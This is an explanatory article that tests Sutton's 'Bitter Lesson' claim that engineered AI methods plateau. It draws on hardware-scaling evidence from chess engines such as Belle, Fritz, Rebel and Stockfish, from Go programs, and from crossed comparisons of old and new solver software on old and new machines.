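# Whether hand-engineered systems also improved with more hardware

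## The claim that engineered methods level off, and how it can be tested

An *engineered method* in artificial intelligence is one whose main structure or knowledge people wrote, as rules, formulas, equations or search tricks, even if a computer fitted some of its numbers to data. A *learned method* gets its main knowledge from data or self-play. People write a general learning procedure, and the computer follows it to adjust a great many internal numbers until the program's outputs fit a body of examples or it wins games against copies of itself. The resulting knowledge is usually stored in a neural network, a large web of simple adjustable units.

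For decades engineered methods produced the best chess programs, weather forecasts, machine translations and speech transcripts. From about 2010 learned methods began to overtake them in one field after another, though not in all. A field's *incumbent* is the engineered method that led it just before learned methods took the lead. Some incumbents survived as *hybrids*, which keep an engineered framework but replace one part with a learned component.

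A common account of this history holds that human knowledge could improve hand-engineered systems only up to a point, while learned methods kept gaining from faster computers. Many of the old hand-engineered programs still run, so researchers can measure whether they had really stopped gaining from faster computers.

### What Sutton claimed

The best-known statement of this account is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from trial and reward), argues that researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. This "always helps in the short term" and pleases the researcher, but "in the long run it plateaus and even inhibits further progress". In his account, the breakthrough then comes from the opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

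The falling price of computing underlies all four steps. A researcher planning a single project treats computer power as fixed, so adding knowledge looks like the only way to do better. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform best.

Sutton's essay makes two separate claims about engineered methods, that they plateau and that they inhibit further progress. He argues that they inhibit progress because time spent on one approach is lost to the other, researchers become psychologically committed, and built-in knowledge complicates programs in ways that leave them less able to exploit general methods. His only argument for the plateau is that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so nobody could ever finish writing them in. His evidence is four histories, of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, each told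 in a paragraph. The essay doesn't plot any method's performance against computation.

Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, sketched the claim as a plot in a 2024 lecture, *Stanford CS25*. The vertical axis was performance "of some kind", and the lines were not based on data. In the sketch, a method with more built-in structure does better when there is little computation, but levels off as computation grows. A method with less structure is useless at first, then overtakes it and keeps improving. A method with still less structure starts improving even later. Chung therefore advised adding the structure that today's computers call for and removing it once they improve, which in Chung's experience researchers seldom do.

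Sutton has since described the lesson more modestly. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Patel suggested that human tuning works but scales much worse than computing power, and Sutton agreed. Later in the interview, he called the lesson an empirical observation about one seventy-year period that need not hold for the next seventy. The claim can therefore be read in a strong version, that engineered methods stop improving, or a weak one, that they improve too slowly to keep the lead. People who cite the essay tend to mean the strong version. An engineered system that was still improving when a rival passed it would contradict the strong version but fit the weak one.

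The claim is also hard to test on programs that combine general search with human knowledge. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and Sutton credits "massive, deep search", which the essay counts as a general method. Learning played little part in that program. But a chess program must also judge the positions where its search stops, and in the programs of that era people wrote the scoring formula. If such a program keeps gaining from faster machines, a defender of the essay can credit the search, and if it stalls, the defender can blame the human knowledge, so no result could count against the claim.

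The solution is to classify the whole program by where its main structure and knowledge came from. By that rule, a chess program with a human-written scoring formula is an engineered method, and search is one of the ways it uses more hardware. The essay's claim can then be tested by checking whether the human-written part stopped the program from improving with more hardware.

In Sutton's account of speech recognition, statistical systems built on hidden Markov models were the general methods that beat hand-coded phonetics in the 1970s. These models treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each producing sounds with certain probabilities. Deep learning later beat them. The statistical systems learned their parameters from recordings, but people had chosen the states, the pronunciation dictionary and the mathematical form of the probabilities, so they too count as engineered. Sutton might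 object to that label, but in Patel's interview Sutton found even large language models an awkward case, because they use massive computation and also take in a great deal of human knowledge. The border between engineered and general methods is partly a convention, but it should stay fixed when comparing fields.

### Four ways to use a faster computer

An engineered program can turn extra hardware into something useful in at least four ways.

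A program that applies a fixed list of rules to a sentence or a medical case gives the same output for the same input on any machine. A computer that is a thousand times faster produces the answers in a thousandth of the time, but they contain the same mistakes. A plot of the program's accuracy against computing power is therefore a flat line, and accuracy improves only when people write more or better rules.

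A hand-engineered system can use faster hardware to search further. A game program or a logic solver explores a tree of possibilities, and a faster machine explores more of it in the same time. If each extra level of the tree multiplies the work by four, each doubling of speed adds half a level. A game program then plays better with the same human-written rules because it applies them to positions further ahead.

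More hardware can let an engineered system fit more parameters to more data. People design the form of the model, and the computer estimates the numbers from data, such as how often one phrase translates another. More memory and processors allow bigger tables and finer distinctions, but the developers also need the text or recordings.

More hardware also lets an engineered system simulate in finer detail. A weather model solves equations of physics on a grid of points. Halving the spacing in all three dimensions gives eight times as many points, and the simulation usually has to take shorter time steps as well. This takes much more computation, but the same equations then represent the atmosphere more accurately.

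Sutton's argument is strongest against programs that run faster on more hardware but produce no better results. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval (2026)* applies it to formal semantics, the attempt to translate language into logic with hand-written grammars. The paper argues that the representations were sound and the bottleneck was annotation, because large projects to label the meaning of sentences depended on people who were slow, expensive, inconsistent and few. Output grew in proportion to human effort, which the paper equates with not scaling at all. This holds only for scaling with computing power, which did not increase output.

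Faster machines help rule-writers indirectly, because a team can try more candidate rules in a week. But the result is a different program, so the improvement comes from the new software.

### Curves, slopes and levels

A *performance curve* plots performance against one input (computation, data or model size) with the rest of the method held fixed. Its *slope* is the performance gained per doubling of that input, and its *level* is the performance at a given amount of that input. A *plateau* is any stretch in which results stop improving, whatever the reason.

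Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the simplest such curve for language models as

C = k log F + b,

where C is a capability score pooled from many tests, F is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, k sets the slope and b the level. With natural logarithms, a doubling of F adds k × 0.69 to the score. Better software can raise b, which lifts the whole line by the same amount everywhere, or raise k, which tilts it so that the benefit grows with the size of the computer.

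The hard part of the test is holding everything except computation fixed. Ho and colleagues estimated k within three families of models, each trained to a single recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. When they instead fitted one line to all the models for which they had training figures, k was 0.22. They had expected a bias in that direction, because newer models had both more computation and better algorithms, so the pooled estimate includes some of the gain from algorithms. The three families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so the size of the bias is uncertain. Slopes read off a chart of yearly records can mislead for the same reason. While many people are working in a field, the chart combines gains from hardware with gains from new ideas, so its slope overstates the effect of hardware. After they leave, the chart can go flat even if the last program would still improve on a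 bigger machine.

"Left behind" can mean different things. In this invented example, three programs take the same test, and the entries are the points they scored.

| Units of computation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered program A | 40 | 43 | 46 | 49 | 52 |
| Learned program B | 55 | 58 | 61 | 64 | 67 |
| Engineered program C | 50 | 54 | 56 | 57 | 57.5 |

A and B both gain 3 points per doubling of computation. A scores 15 points lower than B at the same amount of computation, so it needs 32 times as much to match B. Anyone choosing a program would take B, and A would stop appearing in the records even though it never levelled off. C is the program that Sutton and Chung describe. It starts ahead of A, then gains half as much with each doubling. If both patterns continue, A passes C at 64 units.

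A slope also shows how much a program would improve over time from cheaper computation alone. Chung estimates that the same money buys ten times more computation every five years, or about 3.3 doublings. Program A would therefore gain about 10 points in five years even if nobody worked on it.

The shape of a curve depends heavily on its axes. On a chart with a linear horizontal axis for computation, A's curve appears to flatten, because the first extra unit adds 3 points while the units between 8 and 16 add less than 0.4 each on average. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes equal space, the same numbers form a straight line.

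The choice of vertical axis can mislead just as badly. A speech recognizer might halve its errors with every fourfold increase in computation, from 16% to 8, 4, 2 and 1%. Its accuracy would rise from 84% to 92, 96, 98 and 99%, and the gains of 8, 4, 2 and 1 points would shrink in the same pattern as program C's. On a logarithmic scale, the recognizer's errors would fall in a straight line, while program C's fall from 50 to 42.5 and then level off.

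A fixed test can also make a method seem to level off while it is still improving. Ho and colleagues model a test score as an S-shaped function of capability, flat near 0% and near 100%. If the curve's steepness is set to 1, one extra unit of capability raises a program's score from 50% to 73%, but raises another's from 95% to only 98%. Errors in the answer key can lower the ceiling further. A score that has stopped rising may therefore reflect the test more than the method, so a plateau is credible only if it persists after a change of scale and on a harder test.

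Recent work on language models shows that software can change a slope and that an experiment can detect the change. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained an older type of neural network, the LSTM, and the transformer that replaced it at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Undoing a set of later refinements to the transformer lowered its level but left its slope almost unchanged. Both networks are learned methods and the models were tiny, with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the result is not direct evidence about engineered methods. The same procedure can be applied to them, by running the old method again at several sizes and comparing its line with that of the method that replaced it.

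### Old and new software on old and new machines

Hand-engineered systems improved both because people rewrote the software and because the hardware got faster over the same period. *Hardware gain* is the improvement from running the same software on a faster or larger machine. *Software gain* is the improvement from running newer software on the same machine.

The gain from software alone is easy to measure where vendors sold dated releases. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks (2020)* cites a 21-year series for commercial optimization solvers in which speed on fixed hardware doubled every 13 months. Because the hardware was held fixed, this series cannot show how much hardware contributed, or whether newer releases made better use of it.

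For that one needs a *crossed comparison*, which runs old and new software on both old and new machines. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, staged one as a contest, following a thought experiment by Sebastian Stiller. One team ran new solvers on a computer from 1999, the other ran old solvers on a computer from 2019, and both tried to settle the same set of logic problems within 15 minutes each. The teams finished close together, with a slight edge for new software on the old machine. Adding old software on the old machine and new software on the new one completes a grid of four results. With invented counts of problems solved it might look like this:

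| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 40 | 55 |
| New software | 60 | 90 |

Starting from the old pair, new hardware alone adds 15 problems and new software alone adds 20. Together they add 50. The missing 15 are the *interaction*, the part of total progress that appears only when new software and new hardware meet:

interaction = (new software, new machine) − (new software, old machine) − (old software, new machine) + (old software, old machine)

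which here is 90 − 60 − 55 + 40 = 15. The same quantity has a second reading. New software gained 30 problems from the new machine and old software gained 15, and the difference is again 15. Interaction thus measures how much more the newer program profits from hardware. If both curves are straight, dividing it by the number of doublings between the two machines gives the difference in slope.

This tests part of Sutton's second charge. If human knowledge makes programs less able to exploit computation, then after decades of further engineering, newer software should gain less from a new machine than older software did, and the interaction should be negative. A positive interaction would mean that the engineers had been making their programs benefit more from better hardware.

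The size of the interaction also depends on the units in a similar study of optimization software, *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022). For linear problems, Koch and colleagues put the speed-up at about 20 times from hardware and about 9 times from algorithms, for a total of 180. The interaction is 152 in plain speeds (180 − 20 − 9 + 1) but zero in logarithms, because 180 is exactly 20 times 9. Multiplying the two factors amounts to assuming that a faster machine speeds up old and new programs by the same proportion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its model of AI progress, where capability depends only on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training computation, and concedes that the findings of Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against it.

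Part of the gain from new hardware also depends on a little human work, which complicates the idea of running "the same software" on a newer machine. Koch notes in slides on the solver study that a higher clock speed or faster memory helps an old program without changes, but code tuned for an older chip may need recompiling to run at its best on a new one. Koch also notes that a program can't use newly added processor instructions until someone at least recompiles it.

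The logic contest had further limits that any crossed comparison will share. Some old solvers' source code was lost and another solver would not start on a modern system, so Fichte and colleagues could test only those that still ran. They also had to avoid problems that were too big for the old machine or trivial for the new solvers. The new solvers on the new machine still solved nearly the whole set, so their score had little room to rise, which limits the interaction the contest could measure. For fairness, every solver got one processor core and 512 megabytes of memory, which removed two of the new computer's main advantages. In the other direction, developers tune new software to new machines, so a new program may do badly on a 1999 computer for that reason alone, which inflates the interaction.

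A crossed comparison on only two machines gives two points on each curve, which can reveal a difference in slope but not whether a curve bends. Testing for a bend requires running the old program on machines of at least three sizes.

### Two explanations of a plateau

If an engineered method's published results stopped improving, there are two possible explanations. The method may have levelled off, so that more hardware or data would not have improved it. Or it could still have improved, but its researchers had left for the learned rival, and nobody tuned it, enlarged it or even ran it on the next generation of machines. Sutton's own remark that time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other makes the second explanation more plausible once a learned method starts to win.

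A plateau in a method's record can mean that the method stopped benefiting from more hardware or that people stopped working on it. The natural test is to rerun the last good version with several times the computation or data. If it improves at its former rate, the curve was not flat, and the plateau came from people leaving. If it does not improve, the case for a flat curve is stronger but still open, because that program is only one member of its family. Its developers might have found a new use for the extra hardware had they stayed, which would be a positive interaction between hardware and further development. Steady progress can mislead in the opposite direction, because an active community may keep improving an established system through software alone even if no single version would do better on a faster machine. Judging any field therefore requires both the curve of a fixed program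 and a record of how many people were still working on it.

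## Chess and Go programs before neural networks: strength from deeper search

The effect of faster hardware on a hand-engineered method is unusually easy to measure in chess, because two versions of a program can play each other thousands of times. Stockfish, the best-known chess program of recent years, evaluated positions with hand-written formulas alone until 2020, when its developers added a neural network alongside them. Before then, such programs played better on faster machines mainly because they could search deeper. Go programs built on human knowledge gained little from extra computing time until developers adopted a new kind of search.

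### Elo ratings

*Elo* is a rating scale in which the difference between two players predicts the score between them. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player whose rating is d points above the opponent's should score this share of the points:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal ratings are expected to score 50% each. A rating lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. A match score of s corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)), so a program that scores 75% against its predecessor is 191 points stronger.

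Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from two lists are comparable only if the lists share opponents. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* puts a human master at 2200 and a grandmaster at 2500. Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014 was the highest rating any human had reached, and today's programs are rated far above 3000.

### How a program searches

These programs start from the current position and build a tree of possible continuations. Each level of the tree is a *ply*, one move by one side. Where the search stops, the program scores the position with a *handcrafted evaluation*, a formula written by people. A knight or bishop is typically worth 300 to 350 hundredths of a pawn, a rook about 500 and a queen 850 to 1,000. The formula then adds or subtracts points for features such as pawns close to promotion, freedom of movement and shelter for the king. Regan notes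 that people choose the terms, though in later years programmers set the weights by massive testing.

The program then passes the scores back up the tree. It gives each position the highest score among the available moves if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. It plays the move with the highest resulting score.

*Alpha-beta search* reaches the same answer as a full search with much less work. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it at least 3 pawns ahead against any reply. It then examines one reply to move B and finds that it cuts the lead to 2. The opponent could choose that reply, so B can't be worth more than 2, and the program rejects B without examining the other replies. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, and a full search multiplies its work by that number at every ply. If the program examines good moves first, alpha-beta reduces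 the multiplier to about its square root, or roughly 6.

Deeper search reduces the amount of chess knowledge that must be built into the evaluation formula. A formula with no term for a double attack will still count the loss of a rook if the search reaches the capture two plies later. *Computer Chess and Search* describes an early example from the 1980 world computer chess championship. Belle, which used special hardware to search deeper, convincingly won a playoff against Chaos, which examined only selected moves. The text calls this "perhaps the best evidence yet" that depth can make up for missing knowledge, although it was only one playoff.

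### From speed to rating points

A rule of thumb from around 1980 connects speed to strength. If each extra ply requires 5.5 times as many positions, a doubling of speed buys

ln 2 / ln 5.5 ≈ 0.41 ply.

At 250 points a ply, that is about 100 points per doubling. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, quotes other estimates from the period that each extra ply takes six times as much computation and adds 200 points, which gives only 77 points per doubling.

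Later programmers reduced both the computation needed for an extra ply and the strength it adds. Their programs search unpromising moves less deeply and test whether a position is already won by letting the opponent move twice in a row. Regan reports that with such tricks, an extra ply multiplies the computation by less than 2. The tricks occasionally miss something, so an extra ply also adds less strength. In *Computer Chess Strength*, jack512 asked on a programmers' forum whether the old figures still held, and another member put the modern value nearer 50 points a ply. If each ply multiplied the computation by 1.8, doubling the computation would add 1.18 plies, or 59 points. Grace also found a figure of 60 points per doubling of processor speed in forum folklore.

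These calculations all assume that each extra ply of search adds the same number of rating points. If that were true, a program's rating would rise linearly with the logarithm of its speed, and faster machines would always make it stronger.

### Where the curve bends

Ken Thompson, who built Belle, tested the assumption by playing the program against copies of itself that searched to different depths. In 1982, he found that each extra ply between 3 and 8 added an average of 246 rating points, with no sign of slowing. The next year, he and Joe Condon ran a larger experiment covering 4 to 9 plies, in which each extra ply added an average of 217 points. This time the gains seemed to shrink at greater depths, above a rating of about 2000 by Grace's account. Thompson later called the curve asymptotic, but said that Belle was still on the steep part and that nobody could tell where it would level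 off.

Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reanalysed seven such experiments and found that their matches were too short to reliably measure the difference between opponents. Thompson's matches had 20 games each. By Heinz's formula, a 15–5 result is consistent with a true advantage of about 40 to 480 points. Heinz concluded that each match needed at least 1,000 games, and then played 14,650 games with the commercial program Fritz 6, setting one copy to search a ply deeper than the other.

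| Depths compared | Deeper copy won | Drawn | Deeper copy lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 v 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 v 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

Heinz found with 95% confidence that an extra ply added less playing strength to deeper searches than to shallower ones, but he could not determine how quickly the gain shrank.

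A later series with Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, covers a much wider range. Each match gave one copy twice as many positions to examine per move as the other. These are six of the eleven doublings:

| Positions per move | Elo gain from the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 |
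| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 |

On average, each gain was about 87% of the one before. If that ratio held forever, all further doublings together would add only about 550 points. If the decline slowed even a little, the total gain might have no limit, and eleven measurements are too few to tell which is the case.

Stockfish 8, released in 2016, showed the smallest gain from extra time. With 90 seconds a game, it finished 14 Elo points ahead of an identical copy that had 45 seconds. But the match lasted 100 games, for which Heinz's formula gives a standard error of up to 35 points, so the true gain could have been zero or several times larger.

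So the chess curve does bend, as Sutton's account would predict. The bend need not come from the human knowledge, though.

### Draws and the limit of perfect play

Most experts believe chess is a draw with best play. As programs improve, they make fewer losing mistakes and more games are drawn, so a better program has fewer chances to win. In Heinz's matches, the share of draws rose from 30% to 52%.

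Regan shows that draws can also limit how high ratings can go. A program that drew 10% of its games against a perfect opponent and lost the rest would score 5%, so the perfect player could rate at most about 510 points above it. If the program drew 80%, the gap could be at most about 70 points. A program close to that limit will have a flat curve whether its evaluation was written by hand or learned.

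In Heinz's data, the gains from deeper search shrink even when drawn games are left out. The copy searching 7 plies won 5.6 games for every one it lost to the 6-ply copy, while the 12-ply copy won only 3 for every loss to the 11-ply copy. If draws alone had caused the shrinking gains, this ratio should have held steady.

In 1990 Hans Berliner's team at Carnegie Mellon tested their chess machine Hitech beside Lotech, a version with some of its chess knowledge removed. Hitech gained 195 rating points for each extra ply of search, and Lotech gained 232. This fits Sutton's argument that built-in knowledge makes a program less able to benefit from computation. It would also fit if gains shrink as any program gets stronger, since Hitech was the stronger version. With 16 games per match, the difference may also be due to chance.

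Unlike Sutton, Berliner's team concluded that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". The rival team behind Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, predicted in the same year that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, with critical lines followed beyond 30, would reach a rating of 3400. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Regan places it between the two forecasts and cites a chart that lists it at 13 plies and a rating of only 2700 to 2750. Berliner's team had been too pessimistic about depth, and the Deep Thought team had extrapolated a linear trend too far. The match does not isolate the effect of depth, because Deep Blue's engineers had enlarged its evaluation function as well as its hardware.

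### Old programs on new computers

Self-play measures a program only against copies of itself. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, hippke (2021) instead tested Rebel 6 against a modern opponent on a modern machine. Rebel was one of the strongest program families of the 1980s and 1990s. hippke had first chosen a 1997 version of Fritz, but it could not communicate with modern testing software.

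The chess program Rebel 6 had a rating of 2415 on a Pentium 90, a personal computer from 1994. To see how much it gained from newer hardware, hippke ran it on a newer machine against Stockfish 13, a program from 2021. Stockfish won all 1,000 games in a first run, which showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much. In a second run of 1,911 games, played on rented servers, Rebel drew 18 and won none, which put it 941 ± 63 points behind. Stockfish's rating at this setting was 3630, so Rebel's rating on the newer machine was 2689. Rebel had gained 274 points from what hippke counts as about 200 times the computation. This is 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the newer machine.

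A 200-fold increase in computation is 7.6 doublings, which puts the gain at only 36 rating points per doubling, but that figure is doubtful. The clock allowed about 2.1 seconds a move. At the stated speed of 1.5 million positions a second, the program could search about 3 million positions in that time, not the 17.5 million in hippke's calculation. Rebel's old rating also came from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose games are played at tournament pace, with minutes for each move. The 200-fold figure therefore looks like the ratio of the machines' speeds. The increase in computation per move was probably much smaller, which would make the gain per doubling larger.

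The 274-point gain is also uncertain, because any error in Stockfish's rating carries over to Rebel's. The same post quotes 3544 for Stockfish 13, and using that number would reduce Rebel's gain to 188. The experiment is good evidence that a mid-1990s program still played better on a machine its author never had, but poor evidence for the exact rate of improvement.

Stockfish 3 was released in 2013. Between then and 2021, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish. With 8 times as much computation, Stockfish 3 narrowed its gap with Stockfish 13 by 189 rating points. It needed about 32 times as much to match Stockfish 13.

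The share of the gap that hardware covered depends on how the gap is measured. An independent rating list put the two versions 379 points apart, so the 189 points from hardware covered almost exactly half. The Stockfish developers' own tests of new versions against old ones put the gap at 631 points, which lowers the share to 30%. Such tests exaggerate differences between closely related programs, so the independent list is the better guide to strength against other programs. Measured in doublings, the 8-fold increase was three of the five needed to close the gap, or 60%.

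All these games were limited to 30 seconds or less, and hippke could only presume that longer games would give the same result. A separate check that 30 times the computation made the versions equal used only 10 games. Stockfish 13 also contains a neural evaluation, so the software side of both comparisons includes some learning as well as handcrafted progress.

hippke had earlier run the experiment in the other direction, with a program that was still entirely handcrafted. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes some 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8 played slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. Its rating fell from about 3400 on a modern machine to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second. A 100-megahertz 486, a home computer of 1994, manages 70 million. With the software of 2016, in other words, a desktop machine could have matched Kasparov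 three years before IBM's supercomputer did.

The conversion from positions searched to calendar years is rough. A repeat of the work in 2021 gave a curve with different numbers but the same general shape. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on old hardware. This fits the left-hand side of Chung's sketch, where the method with more built-in structure does better while computation is scarce.

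In 2008 the Swedish association replaced its test computers with ones that had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. Grace estimates that the extra cores and the 64-bit system account for at least 90 of these points, which leaves no more than 30 for the doubled speed. The forum rule of 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for each doubling of processors would have predicted a gain of 140.

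Newer programs often beat older ones running on much faster hardware. Regan cites a test in which a current program on a smartphone decisively beat a ten-year-old one running on hardware 50 times faster.

Although individual programs gained less and less from additional computing power, the best program's rating kept rising steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds a roughly linear rise in the top rating on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 that partly reflects the new test machines. Programmers kept replacing older programs with ones that played better on the same computer.

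### Go: from patterns to playouts

Searching deeply and scoring positions with a fast formula worked in chess but did badly in Go. The standard Go board has 361 points, so each extra ply multiplies the work far more than in chess, and nobody managed to write a fast formula that scored positions well. Go programmers relied on knowledge of the game instead. GNU Go, a free program, matched positions against a database of patterns and used special routines to work out whether groups of stones would live or die.

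Extra time did little for a program like GNU Go. In the forum thread *Computer are strong?!*, where topazg and others discussed how Go programs gain from thinking longer, the developer of Pachi, another Go program, observed that GNU Go's group solver would never find a move missing from its pattern database. A faster computer would not change that. This argument rests on how the program works rather than on measurements of its strength, but it is the clearest case in either chess or Go of human knowledge setting a limit that better hardware could not raise.

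*Monte Carlo tree search*, which Go programs began using in 2006, needs no formula for scoring positions. From the current position, the program plays the game to the end with quick, partly random moves and records who won. After thousands of these *playouts*, it has a winning rate for each move. It stores the rates in a tree, runs most new playouts on the moves that have done best so far, and occasionally tries the others in case their low rates were due to chance. More time allows more playouts, which make the rates more accurate and the tree deeper.

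These programs count as engineered because people still wrote the rules of the search, and many added patterns to make the playouts more sensible. But they relied much less on human knowledge of Go than GNU Go did, and they improved steadily with more hardware. Grace reports that three of them, Pachi, MoGo and FatMan, gained about 100 points per doubling, with diminishing returns.

The MoGo and FatMan figures come from a 2008 study on the small 9×9 board. MoGo was among the best programs of its day, and FatMan was much weaker. To make them equal at the start, the organisers gave FatMan 1,024 playouts a move and MoGo 64, then repeatedly doubled both. Although FatMan needed 16 times as many playouts to match MoGo, the two improved at similar rates.

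At a speed of 10,000 playouts a second, topazg calculated, MoGo's ratings in that study would correspond to these thinking times:

| Seconds per move | MoGo's rating | Gain from the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 2469 | |
| 13 | 2580 | 111 |
| 26 | 2659 | 79 |
| 52 | 2757 | 98 |
| 105 | 2815 | 58 |
| 210 | 2893 | 78 |
| 420 | 2959 | 66 |

The average gain falls from 96 points over the first three doublings to 67 over the last three. topazg had expected the curve to flatten much earlier, but saw clear flattening only at 7 minutes a move and beyond.

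As in chess, the choice of opponent affected the slope. When MoGo played only GNU Go, its ratings at the higher levels were lower than in the main study, where it mostly played other Monte Carlo programs. At those levels it won 95% of its games against GNU Go, so a few more wins or losses could change its rating substantially.

Tests of another Monte Carlo program, Lazarus, show that results can level off because a small board leaves little room for improvement. On 5×5, Lazarus with about a million playouts won all 25 of its games against GNU Go as Black and lost all 25 as White. Black wins with correct play under the scoring rule used, and both programs played almost correctly, so Lazarus could hardly score above 50%. On 7×7, going from 1,000 to 2,000 playouts added 283 points, while the last doubling, to about a million, added 14. On 9×9, where there was still room to improve, Lazarus gained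 about 120 points per doubling between 1,000 and 64,000 playouts.

On larger boards, MoGo needed more computation to reach the same strength, but it still improved as computation increased. To keep its winning rate against GNU Go, it needed about three times as many playouts on 13×13 as on 9×9, and three times as many again on the full 19×19 board. Each playout also takes about 4.5 times as long on the full board as on 9×9, so the total computation was about 40 times greater. Each doubling of playouts on the full board still raised MoGo's strength by about 100 rating points, a little less than the value of one handicap stone, though these matches had only 100 to 200 games.

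Monte Carlo programs also had blind spots. Many used a shortcut that credits a move with the result of every playout in which it appears, even if it was played later in the game. This speeds up learning within the search, but Pachi's author warned that the search may then never settle on the best move. If the playouts keep overlooking a key reply, the program reads long sequences that are wrong, and correcting them can take an impractical amount of extra time. Pachi's author considered this "not much better" than GNU Go's blindness.

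*CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the top rating by year on a server where Go programs play one another, with GNU Go fixed at 1800. After Monte Carlo programs arrived in 2006, the top rating climbed slowly until 2012, when the server closed for three years. After deep learning arrived in 2016, the top rating jumped on the full board, where the older programs had more room to improve, but in Yamashita's reading further improvement on 9×9 has been very hard.

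## Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation before and after 2020

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation as a weighted sum:

v(s, w) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here s is the position, each φ measures one of its features, and each w is that feature's weight, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

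The features include material, freedom of movement, king safety, pawn structure, the square each piece stands on and combinations such as a pair of bishops. The piece values differ between the middlegame and the endgame. A course page from the University of Vermont shows the sum in code, with further terms for threats, space and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can block or capture on their way to promotion. The program calculates each term for one side, repeats the calculation with the colours reversed, and subtracts.

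Every added term also takes time to compute. *Useful data*, a page of test results from Stockfish's developers, lists a 1% gain in speed as worth 2.1 Elo points in games that start with ten seconds on each clock and 1.4 points in games that start with a minute. A new term that slowed the program by 1% was therefore worth adding only if the more accurate evaluation gained more Elo than the slowdown lost.

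### How volunteers' computers tested each change

Since 2013 the developers have tested proposed changes on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest* explains the procedure. A volunteer's machine downloads the source code of the current and proposed versions, compiles both, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results. A statistical test then accepts or rejects the change, typically after tens of thousands of games.

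The tests have to be that long because most improvements are tiny. The Stockfish 11 release notes describe a 50-point gain over version 10 from hundreds of changes, so the average change was worth well under a point. A 100-game match has a standard error of up to 35 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so getting it down to about 1 point takes 100,000 games.

Fishtest had used more than 250 years of processor time to play 165 million games by April 2015, according to figures quoted by the blog Chess for All Ages (2015). Before the release of version 11, one volunteer connected a whole data centre, and the network peaked at 17,466 processor cores and 25,600 games a minute.

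Cheaper computing thus deepened the handcrafted program's search and let developers find improvements that smaller tests would have missed. A crossed comparison counts those improvements as software gain because they make the program stronger on any machine. Part of the software gain in chess therefore depended on hardware too, but it is hard to say how much. Stockfish gained 120 points soon after Fishtest began, but Fishtest may also have attracted more programmers.

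### Progress up to Stockfish 11

The developers later played versions 7 to 15 against one another in games that started with five seconds on each clock. Each version entered once with the normal time and once with 20% more. These are the results for one of three sets of openings, with release dates from Computer Chess Index (2026), an independent rating list.

| Version | Released | Evaluation | Elo above version 7 | Elo from 20% more time |
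|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | January 2016 | Handcrafted | 0 | 38 |
| 8 | November 2016 | Handcrafted | 96 | 40 |
| 9 | February 2018 | Handcrafted | 142 | 39 |
| 10 | November 2018 | Handcrafted | 200 | 38 |
| 11 | January 2020 | Handcrafted | 231 | 41 |
| 12 | September 2020 | Mainly neural | 406 | 38 |
| 13 | February 2021 | Mainly neural | 477 | 28 |
| 14 | July 2021 | Mainly neural | 553 | 28 |
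| 15 | April 2022 | Mainly neural | 628 | 25 |

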